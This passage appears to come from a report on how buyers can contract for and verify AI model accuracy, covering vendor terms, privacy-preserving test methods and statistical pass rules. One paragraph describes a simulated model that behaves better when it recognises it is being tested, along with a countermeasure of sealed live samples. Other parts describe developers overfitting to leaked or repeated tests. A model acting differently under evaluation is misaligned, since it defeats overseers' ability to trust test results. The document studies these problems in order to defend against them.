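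Both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude lost profits. Suppose an employer pays 30,000 a year for a model that helps rank applicants, and a failure costs it 1,000,000. The contract contains no promise about accuracy, so the employer would have to show that the developer broke some other promise, and even then it could recover at most 3% of its loss. In the previous section's example, the developer's own test was worth running alongside the customers' tests only if the developer bore more than 7.5% of each loss.

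The companies accept much more risk over intellectual property. Both will defend a customer against claims that their services infringe somebody's rights, and the liability cap does not apply. They exclude claims arising from the customer's own data. This division is reasonable because the developer, not the customer, chose the training data. It also shows that these companies will accept large liabilities for some things they control.

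Some products come with further limits. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but tells customers not to analyse medical images with it or rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient. Customers who use OpenAI's agents are responsible for supervising them and for their actions.

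Both developers forbid customers from reverse engineering their models, but a customer can still test a model on its own cases.

### When the developer changes the model

A customer that has tested a model needs to know when the developer replaces it. Anthropic's commercial terms have no clause on model changes. OpenAI can update its services periodically and must notify customers only if an update "materially reduces" functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, with 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks companies' terms, found the same five-day limit in the January 2026 version of OpenAI's terms.

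This gives little protection against a loss of accuracy in one setting. If an update improved a model overall but made it worse at reading Portuguese CVs, OpenAI could reasonably say it had not reduced functionality. Even a customer that received notice would struggle to test the new version in five business days.

Customers get more time when OpenAI retires a model altogether. On its page of planned retirements, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which it will shut down on 11 December 2026. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down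 the fine-tuned versions based on it.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. This good advice amounts to a small local test at the customer's expense. Three months may be enough for a customer with labelled past records, but it is short for a silent trial on live cases. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a month, 2% of whom have the condition, would collect about 60 true cases in that time.

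### What the US government gets

OpenAI's standard agreement for federal buyers does not promise accuracy either. On 30 April 2026, the General Services Administration, the US government's main purchasing agency, approved a version with the same disclaimer of accuracy, duty to evaluate outputs and basic liability cap.

The government won some changes. An agency does not have to indemnify OpenAI, and it can get a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the agency has contracted for. The liability cap no longer applies to fraud, or to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. These protections are useful, but none requires the model to work well on an agency's cases.

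An agency could still negotiate a performance target in the order form for a particular purchase. The order form takes priority over the general agreement if the two conflict, so the target could override the disclaimer.

### A toolkit for corporate buyers

The most detailed buyers' clauses come from a committee of the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade group. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, July 2026) sets out opening negotiating positions for companies that buy AI. Several of the drafters work for large corporate buyers, including Caterpillar and Capital One.

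Under the toolkit, the developer warrants that its service will meet a minimum accuracy for each type of task, measured on an agreed set of test cases. The parties can also set a maximum *hallucination rate* (the share of outputs that contain false or unsupported claims) and a maximum rate at which the model refuses permitted requests. Bridge and colleagues think looser language may be enough for a drafting tool, but want specific figures for uses such as medical decisions and hiring.

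The template leaves the accuracy figures blank, which makes sense because they depend on the task. But the schedule is also still "to be drafted", and it should define the test cases, the labelling and how accuracy is measured. Unless the schedule requires testing on the buyer's cases, a developer could meet a 95% target on cases from its existing customers and still do badly on the buyer's.

The parties also need to allow for chance. Suppose the target is 95% accuracy and they score 100 fresh cases a month. A model that is right 95% of the time would miss the target by chance in about 38% of months. It would have about a 75% chance of missing the target two months in a row at some point in a year, which would allow the customer to leave. A worse model, right 92% of the time, would still pass in about 18% of months.

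Using the same cases every month would remove most of this variation, and it could still reveal a change in the model. But an unchanged model would score about the same on those cases even if the customer had started serving very different people, so detecting a change in the setting requires recent cases.

The developer measures performance and sends the customer a monthly report. The customer gets reasonable access to the underlying data, but the parties settle disputes using the developer's data and the agreed method. These terms are generous to developers for a template written for buyers. A buyer would do better to keep its own labelled cases and have the right to rely on them.

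If the service misses an accuracy target in two consecutive periods, the customer can end the affected service without penalty, recover the unused part of any prepaid fees, and seek other remedies, including damages. The template is stricter about downtime. If the service is unavailable for more than 1% of a month, or about seven hours, the customer gets half that month's fee back. A month of inaccurate answers could do much more harm than an outage like that, but it brings no automatic credit.

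The toolkit's best protection concerns updates. A developer that plans a change likely to make performance materially worse must give notice and let the customer either keep the old version or leave. The customer can also stay on a particular version for at least 12 months, after which the developer must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it.

However, the 12 months run from the version's general release, not from the date the customer signs. A hospital that buys a model ten months after release and tests it for two months could begin using it just as the guaranteed period ends. Bridge and colleagues suggest asking for 24 months when a use needs extensive validation. The buyer could also ask for the period to start when its testing ends.

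### Pilots and acceptance tests

The toolkit's performance section includes no test that the service must pass before the buyer accepts it. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a legal advice article for buyers, recommends a pilot before full use, with agreed acceptance criteria and a decision on whether to proceed. It treats a developer's refusal to provide one as a possible warning sign. It also recommends a right to return to an earlier version of the model and a right to leave the contract if performance drifts.

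The article also advises buyers to seek a warranty that outputs "will be accurate and free of any known biases". This is a poor clause without an agreed error rate, because every useful model makes some errors and the developer would breach a literal reading almost immediately. A court might instead read it as a promise of reasonable accuracy, and the parties would then have to argue over what is reasonable. The pilot is much better because the parties have to agree on a standard before the buyer depends on the model.

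The contracts and proposals differ most in what the customer can do about poor accuracy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Bridge and colleagues | National Law Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about accuracy | None | None, beyond matching the documentation | Agreed percentage for each task | Accurate outputs, with no figure |
| Test data | Customer's own choice | Customer's own choice | Agreed set, not yet defined | Pilot data relevant to the customer |
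| Test before acceptance | Customer must evaluate outputs | Customer must evaluate outputs | None in the performance section | Pilot with acceptance criteria |
| Remedy for poor accuracy | None specified | None specified | Exit and refund after two misses, plus other remedies | Credits, repeated work, rollback or exit |
| After an update | No specific right | Exit if functionality materially falls | Keep the old version or leave | Rollback, or exit if performance drifts |

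### Clauses that depend on "good industry practice"

Some model clauses seem to favour the buyer but leave the developer's duty undefined. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers, published a set in October 2023 with one version for suppliers and another for customers. The customer's version includes a way to switch the system off and a duty to return to an earlier version of the system if it malfunctions. But many of its other duties, including those on discrimination and quality standards, depend on "Good Industry Practice", a term the parties must define themselves.

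The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *More model contractual AI clauses*, calls this definition the clauses' "Achilles heel". A developer could accept every clause in the customer's version but still weaken them all by negotiating an undemanding definition. Public buyers may not know which standards to name, and would struggle to check compliance if the chosen standard let the developer assess itself.

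If the St. Gallen screening programme had bought its cancer-detection software under such a clause, and the parties had defined good practice as testing on several makes of machine, the developer might have complied by testing a few Philips images among thousands of others. A duty to report sensitivity separately for each make, with a minimum number of cancers, would have been much harder to meet without discovering the problem.

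Sanchez-Graells thinks the European Commission's model clauses for public buyers have the same weakness, because they too rely on industry standards and on schedules that are left blank. The parties have to set the required accuracy themselves, and a contract that only repeats the AI Act's demand for an "appropriate" level of accuracy gives the buyer no figure to enforce. The clauses also leave acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract, so a public body that adopts them still has to write its own acceptance test and remedy.

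He proposes that binding public standards set the substantive requirements and that contracts assign the work and the cost. This would help small buyers, who cannot negotiate technical definitions with a large developer. But most of the European standards for high-risk systems are still in preparation, and a hospital would need a local test even after they are published.

The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a second set from October 2024, point out that a company selling a system someone else developed will probably not promise more than the developer has promised it. If an employer buys hiring software built on a large language model, the model developer's "as is" terms may therefore limit what the software company will promise. But the software company can test its finished product, so it has no good reason to refuse to promise anything about how that product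 performs.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists other templates for public buyers, from the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American public agencies. It also advises agencies buying an off-the-shelf product to compare the seller's standard terms with their own needs, because they will have less chance to write their own requirements than if they were buying a customised system.

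### Why developers resist

Developers have three main objections to accuracy targets, according to Bridge and colleagues. Accuracy is a matter of probability, the parties may disagree about how to measure it, and it depends on inputs the customer controls. Bridge and colleagues suggest that buyers accept a statistical promise, specify how to measure accuracy, and limit the promise to tasks where measurement is feasible.

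This largely answers the first two objections. Manufacturers in other industries promise failure rates without promising that no product will ever fail, and a contract can specify who labels the cases and what counts as an error.

The third objection is stronger because nobody can guarantee a model's accuracy in a new setting without labelled cases from it or assumptions about how it differs from the old one. OpenAI's customers can use the same model to summarise leases or answer questions about tax. OpenAI may not know which they will choose, so expecting one accuracy figure to cover every use would be unreasonable.

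A developer can still warrant its own test results and promise to keep a version fixed for an agreed period, so refusing every promise is not justified. Refusal is even harder to justify for a company that sells software for one task, such as reading mammograms, because it can test that task at many sites.

Bargaining power often determines what a contract promises about performance. Barbezieux and Cisse (2026) warn in *What should my contract say about AI?* that clauses that look robust in a template can be very hard to negotiate with larger technology providers. The Open Contracting Partnership also warns that unrealistic accuracy demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small clinic is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to rewrite its terms, though it may have more success with a specialist company that needs customers.

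According to National Law Review, some developers will probably refuse to cover losses from inaccurate outputs. The publication suggests that buyers use such a refusal as leverage to get better error detection or human review. These safeguards may be worth more to a small buyer than a promise of compensation it could not afford to enforce. They don't show that the model works, though, so the buyer should still ask for a pilot.

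### Guarantees backed by insurers

Insurance can make it easier for a developer to offer a performance guarantee. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold such insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure. The developer promises its customer that a model will reach an agreed level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the developer owes if the model falls short. The customer then depends less on a young developer's ability to pay.

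Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, offers a different kind of cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that the policy would pay damages and legal fees if a business were sued over harm from an underperforming AI tool. Armilla first assesses the model to establish how well it should perform. A single wrong answer would not be enough for a payout, but the policy might pay if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

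This kind of insurance has an advantage over an ordinary warranty because the insurer risks its own money and so has reason to examine the model. If a developer can get cover at a reasonable price, an outside party has found its claims plausible. The insurer may also be able to compare results across many customers.

The starting measurement matters, however. If the insurer measures a mammography model mainly on Siemens images and covers only a later decline, the policy might not cover poor performance on Philips machines that was present from the first day. A buyer should find out whose cases set the baseline, whether the policy covers the buyer's own setting, and who receives the payment. A policy that pays the developer's legal costs may pay nothing to a hospital where the model missed patients' cancers.

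## How can a model be tested on the deployer's data when neither side will hand over its assets?

A developer and a deployer can now test a model without the developer revealing the model or the deployer revealing its records, and the computing adds little to the cost. But every method of doing this still requires them to trust somebody, and agreeing on the terms can take longer than running the test.

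A test needs the model and the deployer's cases in the same place. Privacy law often protects the cases, and the developer treats the model's weights as a trade secret because anyone with a copy could use the model without paying. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the risks to a hospital of sharing patient data, which are theft or misuse, a breach of privacy law, and public anger. The hospital also has to pay to prepare the data, while the developer may get most of the benefit. This objection is weaker when the hospital is deciding whether to buy the model, because it needs the test result itself.

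Many buyers avoid the problem by running the developer's software on their own data, as Trillium Health Partners did with its X-rays. The problem is harder when the model is available only over the internet, so that every test case goes to the developer, or when the developer will not accept a result it cannot check.

### Moving the data or the model

In the most familiar method, the hospital selects a sample of cases, converts them to a standard format, removes identifying details, obtains legal approval and sends them to the developer. The developer runs the model and returns its predictions. If the hospital keeps the correct answers and scores the predictions itself, the developer sees the cases but not which ones the model got wrong.

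The hospital must trust the developer to run the version it sells and to delete the cases afterwards. It must also trust that nobody will identify the patients. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, warn that researchers have re-identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets. Karargyris and colleagues report that the legal agreement alone often takes several months.

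The developer can instead send the model to the deployer, packaged to run on the deployer's computers. The records then stay where they are, but the developer must trust the deployer not to copy the model and to report the results honestly. This is reasonable for a mammography product that hospitals install anyway, but much less likely for the largest language models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester that has received such a model's weights just so that the tester could keep its questions secret.

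A third party can also hold both the model and the records, run the test and report the score. Neither the developer nor the deployer can then alter the result, but both must trust the third party with their most valuable assets, and each needs an agreement with it.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company operating the computer cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test that works roughly as follows:

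1. The developer or the tester rents an enclave from a cloud company.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Each party compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the cases, both encrypted. Each reviews the other's code, apart from any secret portions, which may use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
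4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Both parties must trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not collude against them, and that the software has no security holes.

In August 2026 Google announced a test of this kind on one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The non-profit AVERI supplied secret prompts from a safety test built by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the tester's prompts. A 2024 trial of the same approach used five rows of data and GPT-2, a small and outdated model.

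The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not check all of Google's code, because some was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Because Google was both the developer and the cloud company, AVERI had to trust the developer far more than the design intends. A deployer should ask for a cloud company and a verifier that are independent of the developer.

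Enclaves slow models down only a little. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) timed several models with and without an enclave. Inside one, Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, took about 1% longer per case, and a much smaller language model took 18% longer. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review.

### Federated evaluation

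In *federated evaluation*, several sites run the model on their own data and return only the scores. The best-known platform is MedPerf, which MLCommons runs for medical AI. A committee first defines the task, the labels and the measures. Each hospital prepares its own records with shared software, downloads the models, runs them locally and decides whether to upload the scores. MedPerf's server never stores patient data or models.

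*MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on the platform, describes two more safeguards. New code has no network access, so a model cannot send records out, and a hospital administrator must approve every run and every upload.

MedPerf's largest published test covered 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans, at 32 institutions on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, found that the models worked well at many institutions but worse at others. They concluded that such models may need adapting to each institution before widespread use.

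MedPerf's original design protected patients better than developers, because each hospital received a copy of the model. Protection for models was still in development in 2023. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that MedPerf can now run inside enclaves, which hide both the records and the model's code. In the brain tumour work, one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

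That example also shows why each site's scores should stay separate. The 2021 design combined scores across sites before sharing them. If these two sites had tested equal numbers of patients, other buyers would have seen an accuracy of 79%, which neither site had.

Federated evaluation also needs skilled staff at every site. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that each site's owners must run the tests themselves, which could exclude the small hospitals that most need help.

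### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust hardware. In *secure multi-party computation*, the developer's and deployer's computers exchange scrambled messages and jointly calculate the model's answers without either side learning the other's data. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues used this method to test a vendor's medical imaging model on private patient data.

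The method is slow for language models. Rajore and colleagues measured 12.3 seconds per case for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 230 times as long as without encryption. At that rate, their test set of 5,153 cases would take about 17.5 hours instead of under five minutes. The two computers would also have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data.

An older image-recognition model took a third of a second per picture, so a hospital could run 5,000 pictures in under half an hour, but those pictures were far smaller than a mammogram. The fastest systems also assume that both parties follow the procedure and know the model's design, though only the developer knows its weights.

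### Proving a score without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for testing language models:

1. The deployer chooses the measure and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights. It cannot swap in different weights later without detection.
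3. Only then does the deployer choose the test cases and send them.
4. The developer runs the model and returns the score with a proof.
5. The deployer checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues estimated that making the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each figure covers a single input of 512 tokens, or a little under 400 words. They added up the times for the main operations, measured on synthetic data, and did not time a complete proof for a real model.

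*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's proposed method takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

At 131 seconds per input, a test on 59 short cases would take just over two hours, and one on 5,000 would take about seven and a half days on one graphics processor. That wait is reasonable for an important purchase. But testing would take longer with the largest language models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters, and with patient records, which are often much longer than 400 words.

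Liang and colleagues' method hides the weights, but the developer sees the test cases. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how to also keep the cases secret from the public by publishing only a fingerprint of the dataset. The proof shows that a committed model reached a stated score on a committed dataset. But whoever makes the proof still needs both the model and the cases, so a developer and deployer who want to hide them from each other would also need an enclave or multi-party computation.

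A proof of this kind guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct. It will still be valid if the labels are wrong or if someone has left out the difficult scans. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which concerns proofs about training data, assumes that the committed dataset is authentic. A hospital should therefore commit to its own records and labels, or have an independent party do so.

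| Method | Who can see the records | Who can see the model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send samples to the developer | Developer | Developer only | Often months for the agreement |
| Run the model at the deployer | Deployer only | Deployer holds a copy | No extra computing |
| Third party | Third party | Third party | No extra computing |
| Secure enclave | Deployer only | Developer only | 1% slower at 7 billion parameters |
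| Federated evaluation without enclaves | Each site sees its own | Each site holds a copy | Staff time at each site |
| Multi-party computation | Deployer only | Developer only, except its design | About 230 times slower at 7 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer | Developer only, except its design | 131 seconds per short input at 13 billion parameters |

If a product can run on the deployer's own computers, testing it there is usually best, because it is simple and the records stay with the deployer. An enclave makes more sense for a large language model, or whenever the developer refuses to hand over a copy. The cryptographic methods are worth the extra effort mainly when the parties will not trust the hardware, or when a developer needs to prove a score to many outsiders.

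### When the developer has seen the test

A developer who has seen the test cases can tune the model to them, even by accident. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 cancers in a test, and the hospital sends the developer the 20 scans the model missed. After the developer trains it on those scans, the model catches all 100, but its sensitivity on new patients could still be 80%.

Leaked test data already affects public tests of language models. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed might have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used services whose terms did not rule out training on what users typed. The estimated total was about 4.7 million test items. A hospital that tries out a chatbot through a consumer account could leak its own cases in the same way. Trask and colleagues cite later research showing that leaked test data inflates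 scores, and that the effect grows with the amount leaked and the size of the model.

The first remedy is to keep the test set hidden and tell the developer only the total score. But the developer needs to see some failures to fix them, so the deployer can split its cases into a set it shares for repairs and a sealed set that decides whether the model passes. Once the deployer shares a sealed case, it should stop counting that case in later tests.

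Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if the developer can try many times, because the best of many scores is usually partly luck. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the one that scored best.

Using fresh cases for every attempt prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test, but an inadequate model can still pass by luck. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate model 5% of the time. If the developer submits ten inadequate versions, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The deployer can limit the number of attempts, or require any version that passes to pass a second test on another fresh sample. With the second test, the chance that at least one of the ten passes both falls to about 2.5%.

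New cases take a long time to collect when the condition is rare, so a small hospital could allow one test attempt per model version, or pool sealed cases with similar hospitals. It could also draw new cases from live use.

### What the agreement should say

Technical protection does not replace a contract, as Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge. If the developer will receive any of the deployer's cases, the agreement should include at least these terms:

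- The developer may use the cases only to test a named version of the model, and must delete them by a set date.
- It may not train the model on them, use them to choose settings, try to identify anyone, or pass them on. If the deployer shares some cases for repairs, the agreement should list them separately.
- The deployer keeps ownership of its records and labels, and both parties may keep the scores.
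- The deployer may publish the results and show them to regulators and other buyers, after giving the developer a short period to point out errors.
- The deployer may not copy or reverse engineer the model.

Developers may resist letting others publish their models' test results. MedPerf's rules let a benchmark's organisers give a model's owner a say in whether others see the model's results. This makes developers more willing to take part, but it could also hide bad results from the next buyer. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer publish a reply but not block publication of the results.

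A ban on training is hard to enforce once the developer has the data, because the deployer cannot inspect the next version of the model. An enclave largely solves this, since the developer never sees the data. MLCommons is working on software contracts for MedPerf that would automatically enforce a dataset's conditions of use.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to sign a special agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified data. To de-identify data, a hospital can either remove 18 types of identifier, including most exact dates, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Removing dates could ruin a test of a sepsis model, which depends on timing, so the hospital may need the expert or a dataset that records only the hours since admission.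 HIPAA does not stop a developer from training on de-identified data, so the contract has to prohibit it.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection, and it still covers records with names removed if the hospital or developer can link them to people. A developer that tests a model on the hospital's behalf needs a data processing contract and may use the records only as the hospital instructs. If it trains its own model on them, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. Sending records to a developer outside the EU requires further safeguards. Running the test inside the hospital avoids most of these problems, though the hospital still needs a legal basis for using the records.

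The GDPR also covers data about borrowers and job applicants, but in the United States, banks and employers are subject to different laws from hospitals. A deployer in any of these fields should settle the legal basis before choosing the technology.

### The laboratories that were never built

A hospital that cannot manage any of this might send the model to a shared laboratory instead. In late 2023, leaders of CHAI, a coalition that later worked with the Joint Commission on guidance for hospitals, proposed a national network of US "assurance labs" to test health AI before hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, envisioned about 30 labs across the country to reflect its different populations. The Biden administration promoted the idea because the FDA lacked the staff to do the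 testing.

Opposition came mainly from Republicans and technology investors. According to Gizmodo, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said at a hearing in May 2024 that such groups showed signs of attempted "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She and three other House Republicans later wrote to the health department that the labs would also stifle innovation, as Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports. The investment firm a16z argued that CHAI's leadership would let Google, Microsoft and other large organisations decide which start-ups could enter the market. Other critics worried about intellectual property, especially if university hospitals ran the labs.

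The objection about competition was serious, because a lab run by a developer's competitors would see the developer's model and could delay its sales. Secure enclaves would protect the model, but the lab would also need independent management and published standards.

CHAI also had practical problems. When about 80 people from its member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still discussing who the labs' customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

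CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025 but did not announce a change of direction until June. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals wanted help monitoring models after deployment more than they wanted tests before purchase. One well-funded hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

By Anderson's account, the plan was already over when the Trump administration made its strongest attack. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote that the government would not let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator or make taxpayers fund assurance labs. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that O'Neill had called CHAI a potential "cartel" and that CHAI had certified two labs. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. The administration's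 hostility would make the plan hard to revive.

Smaller projects have taken up parts of the idea. In May 2025 CHAI announced a partnership with the company BeeKeeperAI to test heart failure models in a secure environment, on de-identified data from two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a lab for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. A hospital with different patients or equipment would still need a local test, and nobody has settled who would pay for it.

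## How could a contract require proof that a model generalises?

A contract can require proof by specifying a test on the deployer's own cases, a pass mark, an expiry date for the result and a payment that depends on the outcome. Researchers have recently proposed most of these terms, but so far mainly in theory and simulations.

Suppose a hospital group receives 2,000 referral letters a month. Clerks now read each letter, assign it to one of twelve clinics and mark it urgent or routine. The group wants a language-model service to do this work. The developer charges 100,000 a year and hosts the model, which the group cannot inspect or retrain.

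### What the evidence must contain

Mukundan and colleagues propose that organisations write a *Validity Case*, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim they use to make a consequential decision. The hospital group might answer its seven questions as follows.

| Question | Answer for the referral service |
|---|---|
| What claim supports the decision? | The service picks the right clinic and urgency for adult referrals |
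| Do the records measure that? | Past bookings show where letters went, which was sometimes the wrong clinic |
| What could undermine the evidence? | The developer's test letters may all have followed a standard form |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | The service did well on a random sample of the group's own letters |
| What use does it justify? | Sorting letters that clinic staff will read, but not rejecting referrals |
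| Who answers a challenge? | A named manager who can move a patient to another clinic |
| When must reliance change? | When there is a new model version, clinic or letter format |

The developer supplies evidence of what the model can do and where it is known to fail. The deployer justifies using the model locally and explains how staff will act on its output. An assessor then decides whether the evidence supports that use. Strong evidence on one question cannot make up for a serious gap on another. Buyers will usually have to ask for the developer's evidence. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a review of 903 AI medical devices on the US regulator's list, which found public reports of a clinical performance study for only 56%.

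The assessor's finding determines what happens next:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the organisation rewords or drops it.
- If there is too little evidence, it gathers more, narrows the use or waits.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, it allows only that use.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, it suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions.

The contract should provide for reconsidering past decisions, because a refund does not help a patient whose letter is still waiting at the wrong clinic. Mukundan and colleagues also want limits on use built into the software and staff procedures, since a restriction stated only in a technical document may have little effect.

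The Validity Case sensibly has no standard pass mark, because the right one depends on the claim and the harm an error would do. But a developer and deployer who don't agree on a pass mark before the test will probably disagree about it afterwards.

### A promise that a test can check

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a more exact promise, which he calls a *conformance claim*. He designed it for regulators, but a purchase contract could use the same parts:

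- a frozen version of the system, including its prompts, tools and memory;
- a declared mix of the cases it will handle;
- a failure rate that it must stay below;
- the level of confidence that the test must reach;
- an expiry date;
- a fallback that takes over if the claim lapses.

His main example has a failure threshold of 5%, 400 test cases and at most a 2.5% chance of passing a model that does not meet the threshold. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would average 20 failures in 400 cases. It would have 11 or fewer failures 1.9% of the time and 12 or fewer failures 3.6% of the time, so a model can have at most 11 failures and pass.

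The same binomial calculation gives the chance of passing for better models.

| True failure rate | Average failures in 400 cases | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 99.9% |
| 2% | 8 | 89% |
| 3% | 12 | 46% |
| 4% | 16 | 12% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.9% |

A model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 89% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 3% also meets the promise, but it would fail the test more often than not. With 1,600 cases and a pass mark of 62, that second model would pass about 98% of the time. A developer whose model is close to the limit should therefore want a larger test, and might reasonably pay for the extra cases.

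### Keeping the test honest

deVadoss also proposes ways to stop people from gaming such a test. His figures all come from simulations, and he tested no real AI system.

Whoever wants the model to pass has a reason to declare a mix with too many easy cases. deVadoss would compare the declared mix with the cases that later arrive and charge a penalty based on the squared differences. Suppose somebody declares 80% simple letters and 20% complex ones, but the real split is 50/50. The sum of the squared differences is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the penalty weight is ten times the value of approval, the penalty is 1.8 times that value. Declaring 55/45 would bring a penalty of only 0.05 times the value, so small, honest forecasting errors are penalised lightly.

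In simulated cases where the true failure rate was above 5%, systems won approval 45.7% of the time without a penalty and 0.2% with this one. His formula charges even an honest party, because no declared mix can predict every case. A contract could charge only for the squared differences without changing the incentive to be honest.

In a purchase, the developer wants easy test cases, while a deployer hoping for a discount might want hard ones. Drawing the cases at random from the deployer's recent records is simpler than a penalty, but the parties still need to state the mix of cases so that they can tell when it has changed.

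Some language models behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. deVadoss simulated a system that fails 6% of real cases but cuts its failures by 60% on any case it recognises as a test. If it recognised every test case, it would pass 74% of the time. He proposes that an auditor secretly choose cases from live use and seal the list in advance, so that neither the system nor the developer can tell which ones count. The same system would then pass 0.2% of the time. This works only if someone independent can judge the outcomes afterwards.

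Every retest gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss compared three rules over 24 tests. In these tests, 70% of versions failed 2% of the time, and the rest failed exactly 5% of the time, a rate that counts as unacceptable.

| Rule for the allowed error | At least one wrong approval | Share of approvals that were wrong (approximate) | Good versions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
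| Halve it at each test | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Keep it the same | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Spend from a budget that grows after each pass | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

Halving soon makes the test so strict that almost nothing passes. deVadoss favours the growing budget over a constant level because it guarantees a limit on the share of wrong approvals, but the constant level did better on all three measures in his own simulation. A purchase contract will rarely need 24 tests, so it can limit the number and divide the allowed error among them. For five tests at 1% each, the pass mark is at most 10 failures in 400. A model with a 2% failure rate would pass each test about 82% of the time.

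An overall test can hide a model's failures in a small group. Suppose a model fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else. It would pass the 400-case test 85% of the time. deVadoss calculates that a separate guarantee for the group requires testing 312 of its members, which would take an ordinary random sample of about 31,200 cases. If the records already show who belongs to the group, someone has to label only the 312. A contract can also set a looser limit for a small group, such as a failure rate below 10%.

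A deployer should estimate the costs of a failure and of handling a case manually before deciding when the fallback takes over. In another simulation, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, and a monitor detected the increase after an average of 55 cases. Switching to the fallback cut total failures from 220 to 41, but if handling a case manually cost more than 19% as much as a failure, the switch cost more than it saved. When the failure rate rose only to 8%, the monitor detected the increase within 1,000 cases less than half the time.

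deVadoss acknowledges two problems that he cannot solve. A deployer that controls the labels can corrupt even a secret test, and a system's own decisions may change which cases arrive later.

### When old evidence stops counting

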